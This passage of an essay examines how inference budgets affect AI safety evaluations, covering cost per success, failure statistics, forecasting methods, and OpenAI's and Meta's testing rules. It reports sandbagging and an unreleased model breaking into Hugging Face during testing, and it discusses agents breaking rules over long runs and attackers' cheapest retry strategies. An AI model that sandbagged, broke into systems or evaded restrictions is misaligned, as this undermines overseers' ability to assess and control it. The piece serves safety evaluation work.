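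Scaling from The Last Ones, at 30 million tokens for 20 hours of work, with an exponent of 1 gives 25,000 tokens for a minute's work and 1.5 million for an hour's. Those figures fit the wording, but the same scaling gives only 60 million tokens for a week's work, not billions. AISI announced a paper on the relationship, but it doesn't appear to have come out by November 2026. It should show which variable the exponent applies to and whether any week-long task needed billions of tokens.

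The rereading of earlier work is one reason to expect an exponent above 1. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) analysed 6,567 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex and found that total input tokens grew as the number of rounds to the power 1.39. Ten times as many rounds therefore took about 25 times as many input tokens. (The bill grows more slowly than that, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.)

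Even with a high exponent, the estimated cost of a single attempt at a year-long task is far below $10 million. A year of skilled work is about 2,000 hours, or 100 times as long as The Last Ones. Exponents from 0.7 to 1.43 put the minimum for such a task between 750 million and 22 billion tokens, which would cost between $900 and $26,000 at $60 for 50 million tokens, the top of AISI's range. An exponent of 1.8 gives about $140,000. These estimates extrapolate a trend far beyond its data, and they assume an agent that can do a year's work at all. If they are even roughly right, a state would spend most of its budget on repeated attempts or on much larger projects.

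The trend doesn't help set the budget for an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' time estimates with the tokens agents used on 500 software repairs and found only a modest correlation (τ = 0.32). About 11% of the repairs rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes. Most of the 500 repairs are short, which weakens any correlation, but an evaluator who set each cap from the expected human time would still cut off some easy tasks.

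### Two hundred years of work for one agent

Time also limits testing. Attempts in *AgentTime* lasted about half an hour on average. At the current pace of releases, at least four successors to the tested model would come out during a year-long run.

A single agent can't spend $10 million in a useful time. Epoch AI's 19-day run on MirrorCode cost $2,600, or about $137 a day, and at that rate one agent would need about 200 years. Spending the money in a month would take about 2,400 such agents running at once, so a state-sized budget would pay for agents working in parallel. If they work independently on a task whose results are easy to check, an evaluator can measure the success rate of one agent and calculate the chance that at least one of the 2,400 succeeds. If they share findings and divide the work, as the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project may have done, tests of one agent predict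 the group's result much less reliably.

Attackers also have to wait for long runs to finish. Someone who gets access to a model on release day can't finish a year-long run before an evaluator who started the same day, and the developer can start earlier. Testing that continues after release could therefore find a danger that only appears in long runs in time for the developer to restrict access. This doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

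### Cheaper capabilities and dearer frontiers

Brown thinks a 10,000-fold drop, from $1 million to $100, is possible within a year. Measured prices have fallen more slowly, though estimates of how much vary widely between studies.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices at the time. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that the price per token fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing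 tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

| Study | What it prices | Annual fall | Time from $1 million to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 1.4 to 4.2 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | Completed tasks | 13-fold | 3.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5.7 years |
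| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | 18 years |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A reasoning model can cost less per token than its predecessor but more per answer because it writes so much more. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues find slower price falls than Cottier and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out 2023, when prices may have dropped unusually fast. Zhu tracks the whole market, whereas the other three studies track the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance.

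An attacker would look for that cheapest way, so a 5- to 13-fold fall in cost each year is probably the best guide. Zhu's finding of no quality-adjusted fall in cost per completed task is weak evidence against the other estimates, because its token counts come from one measurement in mid-2026 and its series cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu's per-token index is a better reason for caution, because it didn't fall between January and July 2026. The benchmarks behind these rates also consist mostly of short questions, and the cost of attacks that take days could change at a different rate.

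If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a $1 million capability would cost between $10,000 and $40,000 after two years. But most of that drop would come from new models, since the posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. If a model tests as harmless below $100,000, the result may therefore hold for that model for some time, at least while its scaffold stays the same, but may be weak evidence about its successor. This supports Brown's advice to use expensive runs as a preview of later models.

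Evaluators can't wait for prices to fall, because although last year's ceiling gets cheaper to reach, each new ceiling costs more than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending.

### The price of one success

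Much of the information a safety decision needs can be obtained without measuring a ceiling. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, this expected cost is c/p.

In one of its challenges, a leading model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Both success rates look very low, but many criminals could afford either price.

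The second price is very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the reported rate came from a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from $190 to $38,000.

It also depends on when the tester gives up. Successful runs of the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, while failed ones could continue for 1,000 iterations. An attacker who abandoned runs sooner might pay much less. On hard challenges, both AISI and Irregular observed the expected fall and then rise in cost per success as the cap increased. A simple model shows where the low point might lie. Suppose most runs fail and use their whole budget B, and success grows with the logarithm of the budget from B₀, the smallest budget that ever works:

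p(B) = k · ln(B/B₀)

cost per success ≈ B / (k · ln(B/B₀))

The expected cost of a success is lowest when each run's budget B is e·B₀, or about 2.7 times the smallest budget that ever works. Real tasks will differ, since AISI's logarithmic pattern describes averages over many tasks. But an attacker who can retry freely may do best with many runs of moderate length, however much money is available. Evaluators can estimate that attacker's costs without paying for a $10 million run.

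When every run fails, an evaluator can't calculate the cost per success, but the total spent still gives a lower bound on it. After n failures, with n reasonably large, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is more than a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spends $30,000 on a task without a success can say that this model, with this scaffold and cap, probably needs more than $10,000 per success. Doing this for all 71 exercises would cost about $2.1 million. Showing with the same confidence that a success costs more than $10 million would cost $30 million per task. That is far less than the $590 million for 59 full-length runs, but the result would apply only to an attacker who retries with the tester's cap. Irregular recommends adding a safety margin, because real attackers may have better agents, and reporting token counts alongside dollar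 costs, because prices change.

Irregular intends cost per success as a measure for attackers who go after many targets, can try again and lose little by failing. It fits poorly when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close the way in. A state attacking one well-guarded system often faces that risk, so cost per success may be least informative for Brown's $10 million attacker.

### Matching the measure to the attacker

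A note METR published in July describes further measures but mostly doesn't recommend one over another. For safety tests, the choice can be based on who the attacker is and what they want to do.

| Measure | Threat it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed spend | A group with a known budget | The group can spend more than the tester did |
| Spend needed for a fixed score | One specific dangerous act, such as taking over a network | The model never manages it |
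| Points gained per tenfold increase in spend | An attacker whose budget is unknown | The curve bends beyond the tested range |
| Human cost divided by AI cost for the same result | A state that could hire experts instead | Nobody knows what the experts would cost |
| Cost per success | Criminals who can retry against many targets | Failure has serious consequences |

A score at a fixed spend is the easiest to report, but the choice of budget can decide which model looks more dangerous. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test built from scientific software, gave agents up to an hour per task. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes. In the final results, Fable solved 67.1% at $7.90 per task and Astra 63.1% at $3.56. (The ten-minute figures come from the longer runs, not from runs with a ten-minute limit.)

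Capability thresholds usually describe something a model can do, so the best measure for them is the money needed to reach a fixed score. An evaluator can then report what the task costs and compare that with the budgets of different attackers. The cost should include more than tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that paid search and domain-lookup services made up a significant part of the total cost of several runs on a defensive security test. Opus 4.8 scored highest on that test with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used, so the model that used the most tokens wasn't the most capable.

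Comparing the price with human labour shows how much the model adds for someone who could already hire experts. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $12,000 to $102,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour, or about 50 to 400 times as much. The same ratio would let a state attempt far more projects with the staff and money it has, even though it may care little about saving $100,000 on one program.

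None of these prices accounts for an attacker who gets only one try and so needs a high chance of success. For that attacker, raising the chance from 95% to nearly 100% may be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. METR suggests measuring such gains with −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This measure rises by one each time the failure rate falls tenfold. A large budget still helps if the attacker can build a copy of the target and rehearse on it, because failures there alert nobody.

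## Predicting high-budget performance from cheaper runs

Evaluators can't afford to test a model at every budget an attacker might have, so they want to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. In March, AISI suggested extrapolating from the capability curves that evaluators already measure. It later said it was developing forecasting methods, but still listed whether cheaper runs can predict high-budget performance as an open question. The chance of success over repeated independent attempts is simple to calculate, and the calculation shows that a test with no successes proves little. There is no agreed formula for single long runs, and the few empirical tests of prediction cover a much narrower range of budgets than safety decisions need.

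### What a series of failures rules out

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen only failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest success rate left is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Success rates ruled out | Chance of success in 1,000 tries at the highest rate left |
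|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% | almost 100% |
| 59 | above 5% | almost 100% |
| 355 | above 0.84% | 99.98% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 63% |
| 300,000 | above 0.001% | 1% |

Someone who can afford a million tries has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once, even if each try has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a million tries would cost $10 million. Ruling out a success rate that low on a single task would take about 300,000 failed runs, which would cost about $3 million.

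The number of tries an evaluator needs grows in proportion to the number the attacker has. An evaluator needs about K tries, all failing, to show that an attacker with K tries has less than a 95% chance of success, and about 58 times K to show that the chance is below 5%. Brute-force testing therefore can't give strong reassurance with fewer tries than the attacker would make. Any method that uses fewer has to assume how success rates behave where nobody has measured them.

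The 355 runs are five runs on each of AISI's 71 cyber exercises, and the limit of 0.84% applies to the average success rate over all of them. Suppose the true average is 0.5%. The model might have that rate on every exercise, or it might solve one exercise 35.5% of the time and the others never. It would fail all 355 runs about 17% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second, so we can't tell from a test with no successes which case is true. After 1,000 tries at each exercise, the model would solve nearly all of them in the first case and only one in the second.

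### When more tries stop helping

If the success rate per try, p, is exactly zero, extra tries never help. But an evaluator can't distinguish a p of zero from one in a billion, however many failures they observe, so they can only show that p is too small for a particular attacker to exploit.

Attempts can also share an error. If a model always misreads the same line of a protocol, it will repeat the mistake in a thousand fresh attempts, however well it does on similar tasks. An attacker may be able to avoid the mistake by changing the prompt, the scaffold or the model, any of which can change p. A thousand identical failures are therefore weaker evidence about a thousand varied attempts than the formula suggests.

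An imperfect checker also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a model finds the right answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. In a million attempts, the checker would accept about ten right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. A user who picked an accepted answer at random would be right about 1% of the time, and more attempts wouldn't improve those odds.

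*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the paper that did most to popularise repeated sampling, found this limit in practice. Its lead author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown. METR quotes the paper's finding that, without an automatic checker, the usual ways of picking an answer, majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers), stop improving after several hundred samples.

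### How a mix of difficulties produces a power law

With a good checker, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. The rise was often close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They also fitted it with an exponentiated power law, which can take the form

pass@k = exp(−a · k^(−b))

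This regularity is surprising, because success on any one task doesn't follow such a curve. For a task with a small success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is about e^(−pk), which falls exponentially. The power law comes from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that for small p, the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1), with α above zero. Averaging the failure rate over these tasks gives

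∫ e^(−pk) · C · p^(α−1) dp = C · Γ(α) · k^(−α)

where C and Γ(α) are constants. Easy tasks drop out after a few tries, and those that remain unsolved after k tries mostly have success rates of about 1/k or less. Each tenfold increase in tries then divides the failures that remain by 10^α.

With α = 0.3, for example, this factor is about two. A model that solves 23% of tasks on one try might fail on 44% of them after ten tries, 22% after 100, 11% after 1,000 and 6% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries adds fewer percentage points to the success rate than the last, though someone who saw only the first few results could mistake the rise for a straight line.

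Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) worked out this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* It implies that performance at large k depends almost entirely on the distribution of success rates near zero, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Whether a model solves a task 25% or 75% of the time hardly matters. However, a small test measures success rates near zero least accurately.

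A test with few tries per task can even show a plateau where there isn't one. Imagine a model that solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 0.02% of the time. After 20 tries per task, it would have solved 50.2% of them, only 0.15 points more than after ten tries. This curve has levelled off by McFadyen and colleagues' cut-off of one point per tenfold increase, yet after 20,000 tries the model would have solved 99%. AISI plans to set "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing, and it would need to guard against flat stretches like this one.

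### Forecasts checked against 10,000 attempts

Kazdan and colleagues tested several forecasting methods on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from Code Contests (competitive programming), MATH, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which "success" means getting the model to comply. In their main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem, to forecast the success rate at up to 1,000 attempts per problem, which is 10 to 20 times as many.

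The most common method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of k, did worst and often forecast success rates above 100%. (The exponentiated form given above can't exceed 100% if a and b are positive, so not every power law has this problem.) The method that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to fit the spread of difficulties did better, but it consistently underestimated success at large k, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

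Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. This gave the most accurate predictions across the models and datasets they tried. They also use more of the testing budget on the problems with the fewest successes. This helped in simulations, but they couldn't isolate how much it helped on real data.

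Their formula for the ideal division of attempts shows why forecasting is so hard. To forecast success in k tries, an evaluator should give each problem a number of attempts proportional to

√( p · (1 − p)^(2k−1) )

For a forecast of k tries, the most informative problems are those the model solves with probability p = 1/(2k) per attempt. When k is 1,000, the model solves such a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, so an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no success 95% of the time.

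The beta distribution also assumes that performance has no ceiling below 100%. It spreads the tasks over success rates above zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. The exception is when every attempt on every task has failed. The best fit then shrinks all the rates to zero and forecasts no success at any budget, but this doesn't establish that the model will keep failing. The method is therefore most useful when a model has begun to solve some of the tasks.

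Kazdan and colleagues also note that large developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond the range their paper covers. The method assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't cover an agent that reflects on its mistakes or repairs code after seeing it fail. Much of a long run consists of this kind of work.

### Four forecasts from the same two scores

Evaluators usually estimate performance on longer runs by extrapolating from the capability curve. For example, AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Its score rises 25 percentage points as the budget rises 25-fold, or 1.4 powers of ten, so the slope is about 18 points per tenfold increase. Extending this line on a logarithmic budget axis gives 66% at 5 billion tokens and 100% at about 410 billion.

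If 50 million tokens cost $10, then 410 billion cost about $82,000. Even at $60 per 50 million, the most AISI paid for a run, they would cost less than $500,000. At $10 million the straight line predicts a score of 137%, which is impossible, so it must bend somewhere between the budgets evaluators use and the one Noam Brown worries about, but the two measured scores don't show where.

Other curves pass through the same two scores. On the constant-factor curve in the table, failures fall by the same factor with each tenfold increase in budget, as in the power law for repeated attempts. The logistic curve is the S-shape that statisticians usually fit to success rates. The last row shows the result if the model gains nothing after 50 million tokens.

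| Assumed curve | 500 million tokens ($100) | 5 billion ($1,000) | 50 trillion ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48% | 66% | 137% |
| Constant factor | 44% | 55% | 81% |
| Logistic | 66% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Flat after 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |

One more measurement at 500 million tokens would help considerably to rule out the logistic or the flat curve, but it would help much less to distinguish the straight line from the constant-factor curve. An evaluator would need roughly 600 runs, costing $60,000, for a gap of four points to reach two standard errors. Even if performance followed the straight line up to 500 million tokens, it could still flatten at 600 million.

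METR's note on measuring agents describes two common patterns in how performance changes with inference budget, a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a power law, and adds that there may be no consistent relationship. Earlier models are little help in telling which of these applies, because the largest useful token budget grew over time in the data MIRI examined. A newer model will therefore probably keep improving past the budget where an older one levelled off.

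Even if the straight line held, going from 30% to 48% would add $90 to the price of a run, the next 18 points would add $900, and the 18 after that would add $9,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that a logarithmic axis makes these rising costs easy to miss.

### Wrong answers and unfinished work

Two models with the same score at the cap can differ in how much they would gain from raising it. A model that has settled on wrong answers to all the tasks it missed won't improve, but a model that was still working on them might.

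*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) builds this distinction into the forecast. It uses methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends. A response that reaches its token cap is treated as censored, meaning that nobody knows when it would have finished or whether it would have been right. For a chosen budget, the method estimates the chances of a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer yet.

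McFadyen and colleagues report enough detail to do a simple version of this for their agents. The table covers runs with oracle feedback. A run ended when the agent solved the task, kept repeating an answer or ran out of tokens. A higher token cap alone could improve only the runs that ran out of tokens, so the last column gives the highest success rate it could produce.

| Benchmark | Solved | Ended on a repeated answer | Ran out of tokens | Limit with a higher cap |
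|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |

These limits restrict predicted scores much more than a straight-line forecast does. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores with oracle feedback rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens between the usual budget and the cap of 5 million. If scores kept rising at that rate, they would pass the limit of 53.7% at about 16 million tokens.

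The limits apply only to single runs under the same stopping rule. Restarting from scratch can exceed them. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs with the same total budget as a single run solved 60.6% of the questions.

Survival methods can use runs with different caps, but they can't extrapolate past the longest one without assuming a shape for the curve. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) addresses a version of this problem. For each new task, it predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to succeed, and it aims to make these bounds hold for a guaranteed share of tasks. But if a run stops before reaching its bound, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the bound was right, so the method reserves part of the budget to let some runs continue. An evaluator who wants to forecast high-budget results could similarly choose a few tasks at random and run them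 to a much higher cap than the rest.

Low-budget runs can also mislead because an agent may act differently depending on the budget it expects. METR points out that the early part of a long run matches a short run only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened, and not on how much time it expects to have. Someone with a week may use the first day to build tools, and would look unproductive beside someone with a single day. It is therefore safer to forecast a week-long run from the first day of agents that expect to have a week.

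### How forecasts for agents have turned out

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) contains the most direct test of forecasting for agents. It mainly studies whether language models can predict how other models' training will go, but it also applies its method to research agents that work on a task for hours or many iterations. The forecaster sees an agent's best score so far over the first 5–20% of the budget and predicts the rest of the curve.

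Zhao and colleagues compare the forecasts with a simple guess that the agent will stay at its latest score. A skill of 0 means the forecast does no better than this guess, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative number means it does worse.

No method tested predicted single runs better than the baseline guess, which corresponds to a skill of zero. Over 47 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and a conventional curve-fitting method had −0.08. Anthropic's Opus 5, which gave valid forecasts for 46 of the tasks, had −0.05. All three confidence intervals include zero. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings raised its error by 27%. On the smooth loss curves of ordinary model training, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66. Agents' curves are harder to predict because they have long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and the forecasters predicted gains that did not occur.

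Combining runs improved the forecasts. Given the first 20% of every run on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33 over 100 tasks (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.55). Its typical error was about a third lower than that of the simple guess, but a simple statistical baseline did just as well. The language models were better than the baselines at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. Its ranking also improved with more runs per task, from a correlation of 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight.

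An evaluator could use such a ranking to choose which tasks to give an expensive run. The ranking is much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast the results of those runs. Going from 20% of a budget to all of it is a fivefold increase, while going from a $100 test to an attacker with $10 million is a 100,000-fold increase.

In a few other cases, someone kept increasing the inference budget after performance had begun to rise. METR's note quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, which solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. With retries on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two figures gives 30% at a million, so here the simplest forecast held over a further thousandfold increase.

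Extrapolation did worse on the NanoGPT speedrun. A straight line through GPT-5.5's improvements at $160 and $2,300 predicts 1.32% at $9,400, but the actual figure was 0.94%. The forecast was 40% too high after only a fourfold increase in spending. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 overestimates its improvement by about 29%. Extrapolating Opus 4.5's rising curve would also have overestimated its result in Jurkovic's test with a higher cap.

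These cases are too few and too different to establish a rule, but AlphaCode's result came from many separate tries at short problems, where the theory of repeated sampling applies. The failures came from long runs, in which an agent can run out of new approaches. More tests of this kind would take little extra compute, because the long runs already exist. For example, McFadyen and colleagues could fit curves to the first tenth of each token budget and check how well they predict the rest.

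### Forecasting what a model will do

All of these methods forecast capability, for which only the best result counts. Safety evaluators also want to know how a model will behave during a long run, such as whether it will break a rule or try to get around a restriction. A single bad act can matter even if the rest of the run goes well.

Some behaviour is predictable from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each query in a test set is to produce a harmful response. It found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and used this to make forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude in query volume. Such forecasts can help a developer predict what will happen when millions of people use a model. They don't show what one agent will do in the third week of a task, because they extrapolate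 to more queries rather than to longer runs.

Estimating the risk of a long run from shorter ones depends on whether the risk per hour stays constant. Suppose it does, and an evaluator watches 100 runs of ten hours each and sees no violations. With 95% confidence, the rate is then below about 0.003 per hour. At that rate, a month-long run of 720 hours would have an 88% chance of at least one violation. To bring this upper limit down to 5%, the evaluator would need about 42,000 hours without a violation, or 4,200 ten-hour runs. That is expensive but feasible, since the runs can happen at the same time.

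If the risk grows during a run, even 4,200 clean short runs prove little about the final week of a long one. There is reason to expect such growth, because an agent may gain access to more systems as it works and may lose track of its original instructions when software repeatedly summarises its history. The tests by McFadyen and colleagues measure whether an agent eventually succeeds, so they can't show whether it becomes less careful during the run.

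Noam Brown may therefore be right that being sure of a model's behaviour over a month requires a month-long run. But one such run could make further testing quicker. An evaluator could save the agent's state each day and start many short continuations from each saved point to estimate the risk per hour late in the run without repeating the first weeks. All the continuations from one run would share its history, though, so evaluators would still need several month-long runs to find out how much that history matters.

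## What safety frameworks and system cards say about the budget

Brown thinks most safety tests ignore inference compute, and he wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. Companies set their testing rules in safety frameworks and report the tests of a particular model in a system card. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks both address how hard testers should push a model, but their general testing rules don't specify a token cap, time limit or dollar amount.

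METR (2026) says it typically reports each agent's score at one fixed spend, and considers this sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a low spend. AISI notes that budget caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but that anyone who sets one assumes a bigger budget would change little.

A company can defend that assumption by showing either that the model's performance has plateaued or that no relevant attacker could use a larger budget than the tester did. Meta's rules rely on the first argument and OpenAI's on the second.

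### OpenAI's adversary has no stated budget

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from an AI model. Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model on the relevant tasks.

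In principle, this already meets Brown's demand, because what an adversary can extract from a model depends on their budget. But "highest-capability settings" covers only part of the inference budget. A reasoning model often has a setting for how much it thinks before each answer. The top setting doesn't determine how many steps an agent may take, how often it may restart or how many copies may work together. AISI could have used the same setting for its runs of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

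OpenAI acknowledges that any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It promises to account for this uncertainty and retest as needed, but its rules on measurement don't include a safety margin.

This matters because OpenAI uses automated tests to assess every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model scores below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

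Suppose an indicative threshold is 20%. AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, would be below the threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. The committee is supposed to weigh all the evidence, not just the score, and it can order a "deep dive" with outside experts or more expensive tests. But a low score at the smaller budget would give it no particular reason to look further.

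OpenAI has a stricter rule for a similar problem. Sandbagging is when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome it, OpenAI's proposed response is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. Testers could treat unfinished runs the same way and count every run that used up its tokens as a success. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, this would raise the TerminalBench score by about 13 points but leave the SWE-Bench Pro score almost unchanged. The adjustment would cost nothing, and it would be large only where the cap had stopped many runs. (It wouldn't cover an attacker who starts again many times or uses a better scaffold.)

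Under its framework, OpenAI also retests a released model after a significant change in how it deploys it, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant new features. A setting that lets customers run the same model for ten times as long might count as a new feature, but OpenAI doesn't mention that case. Meta's corresponding list is more relevant to the budget because it includes new scaffolding and automated research workflows.

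Some of these gaps exist because OpenAI last updated the document in April 2025, seven months before the first model to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget in AISI's and Irregular's cyber tests. OpenAI already knew that reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and gave this as one reason for needing quicker, automated tests.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The company hadn't been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin doesn't attribute the mistake to a small test budget, but the episode shows that a capability estimate can determine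 which safeguards a company uses.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite yet. *Path to Astra* (1 September) still judged GPT-6 Astra against the existing framework's Critical threshold for cyber capability. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late that month, said OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks companies should need before continuing a training run. That framework may or may not be part of the rewrite.

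### Meta's budget runs to a plateau, or to the end of the context window

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. It has the more specific rule on inference compute. Meta says it will give agents a "generous" number of tokens, up to either the model's maximum context length or the point where performance levels off.

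If testers always continued until performance plateaued, a single score would be enough by METR's standard. They would also have to measure a capability curve to tell that performance had levelled off. But the rule doesn't define a plateau, and it lets testers stop at the context window instead.

That alternative is hard to interpret. Because an agent rereads its history at every step, its total token use can far exceed its context window. If each step adds s tokens to the history and the window holds L, the total by the time the window is full is roughly

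total tokens ≈ L² / (2s)

With a window of 200,000 tokens and steps of 1,000, the total is about 20 million tokens. With steps of 4,000 it is about 5 million, and with a window of a million tokens and steps of 1,000 it is about 500 million. If Meta instead means that the total may not exceed the context length, the budget in the first case is 200,000 tokens, a hundredth as much.

The difference could change the result of a test. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, took at least 30 million tokens to complete, and Meta tests for attacks of this kind. An agent that stopped at 20 million tokens because its context window was full would probably fail, even if it could have finished with more tokens. Context compaction would let it continue, and Meta promises a scaffold suited to the task, which might well include compaction. Still, the size of the context window is a limit of the model's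 design that an attacker can work around.

Meta also promises to read agents' transcripts for spurious or easily fixed failures. This is good practice because a transcript can show when an agent has misread the task or given up early, problems that a bigger budget doesn't fix.

Meta wants its risk assessments to capture the upper bound of the risk, while OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on capability. OpenAI's interpretation is safer for any test with a finite budget. Meta's would be justified if performance had levelled off under the best scaffold an attacker could build, or if testers had added a margin for what they might have missed. For models with public weights, Meta tries to get closer to an upper bound by training the model on the dangerous domain before testing it, but this training doesn't make up for runs that end too early.

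### What ten attempts can rule out

Meta's cyber rules set the number of attempts at ten but don't state how long each attempt can be. Testing starts with simple challenges, such as getting into a single vulnerable machine. If a model's pass@10 is below 75% in every category of these challenges, Meta rates its cyber risk as "moderate or lower" and doesn't require more realistic tests.

If all the challenges in a category were equally hard, a pass@10 of 75% would mean a 13% chance of success on each attempt. A model just below the 75% threshold would then solve almost all of the challenges if it had 50 attempts at each. A model that always solves 74% of the challenges and never solves the rest would also be just below the threshold, but more attempts wouldn't help it. Meta could tell these models apart without running more attempts by counting how many of the ten succeeded on each challenge.

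The rule is a reasonable first screen, because a model that needs dozens of attempts at a simple puzzle is unlikely to carry out a long attack on a defended network. The strongest models probably clear it by a wide margin, since Mythos Preview solved even the longest exercises in AISI's suite every time. The verdict on those models therefore depends on the second stage.

In that stage, a model can reach "high" risk by completing at least one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, without setting off any alerts. Meta gives this as an example of "reliable and consistent success", but one success in ten attempts is neither reliable nor consistent. A model that breaks in undetected 20% of the time has an 89% chance of meeting the condition in the example, though few people would call it reliable. The example would therefore probably restrict this model, while a threshold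 that required reliable success would clear it.

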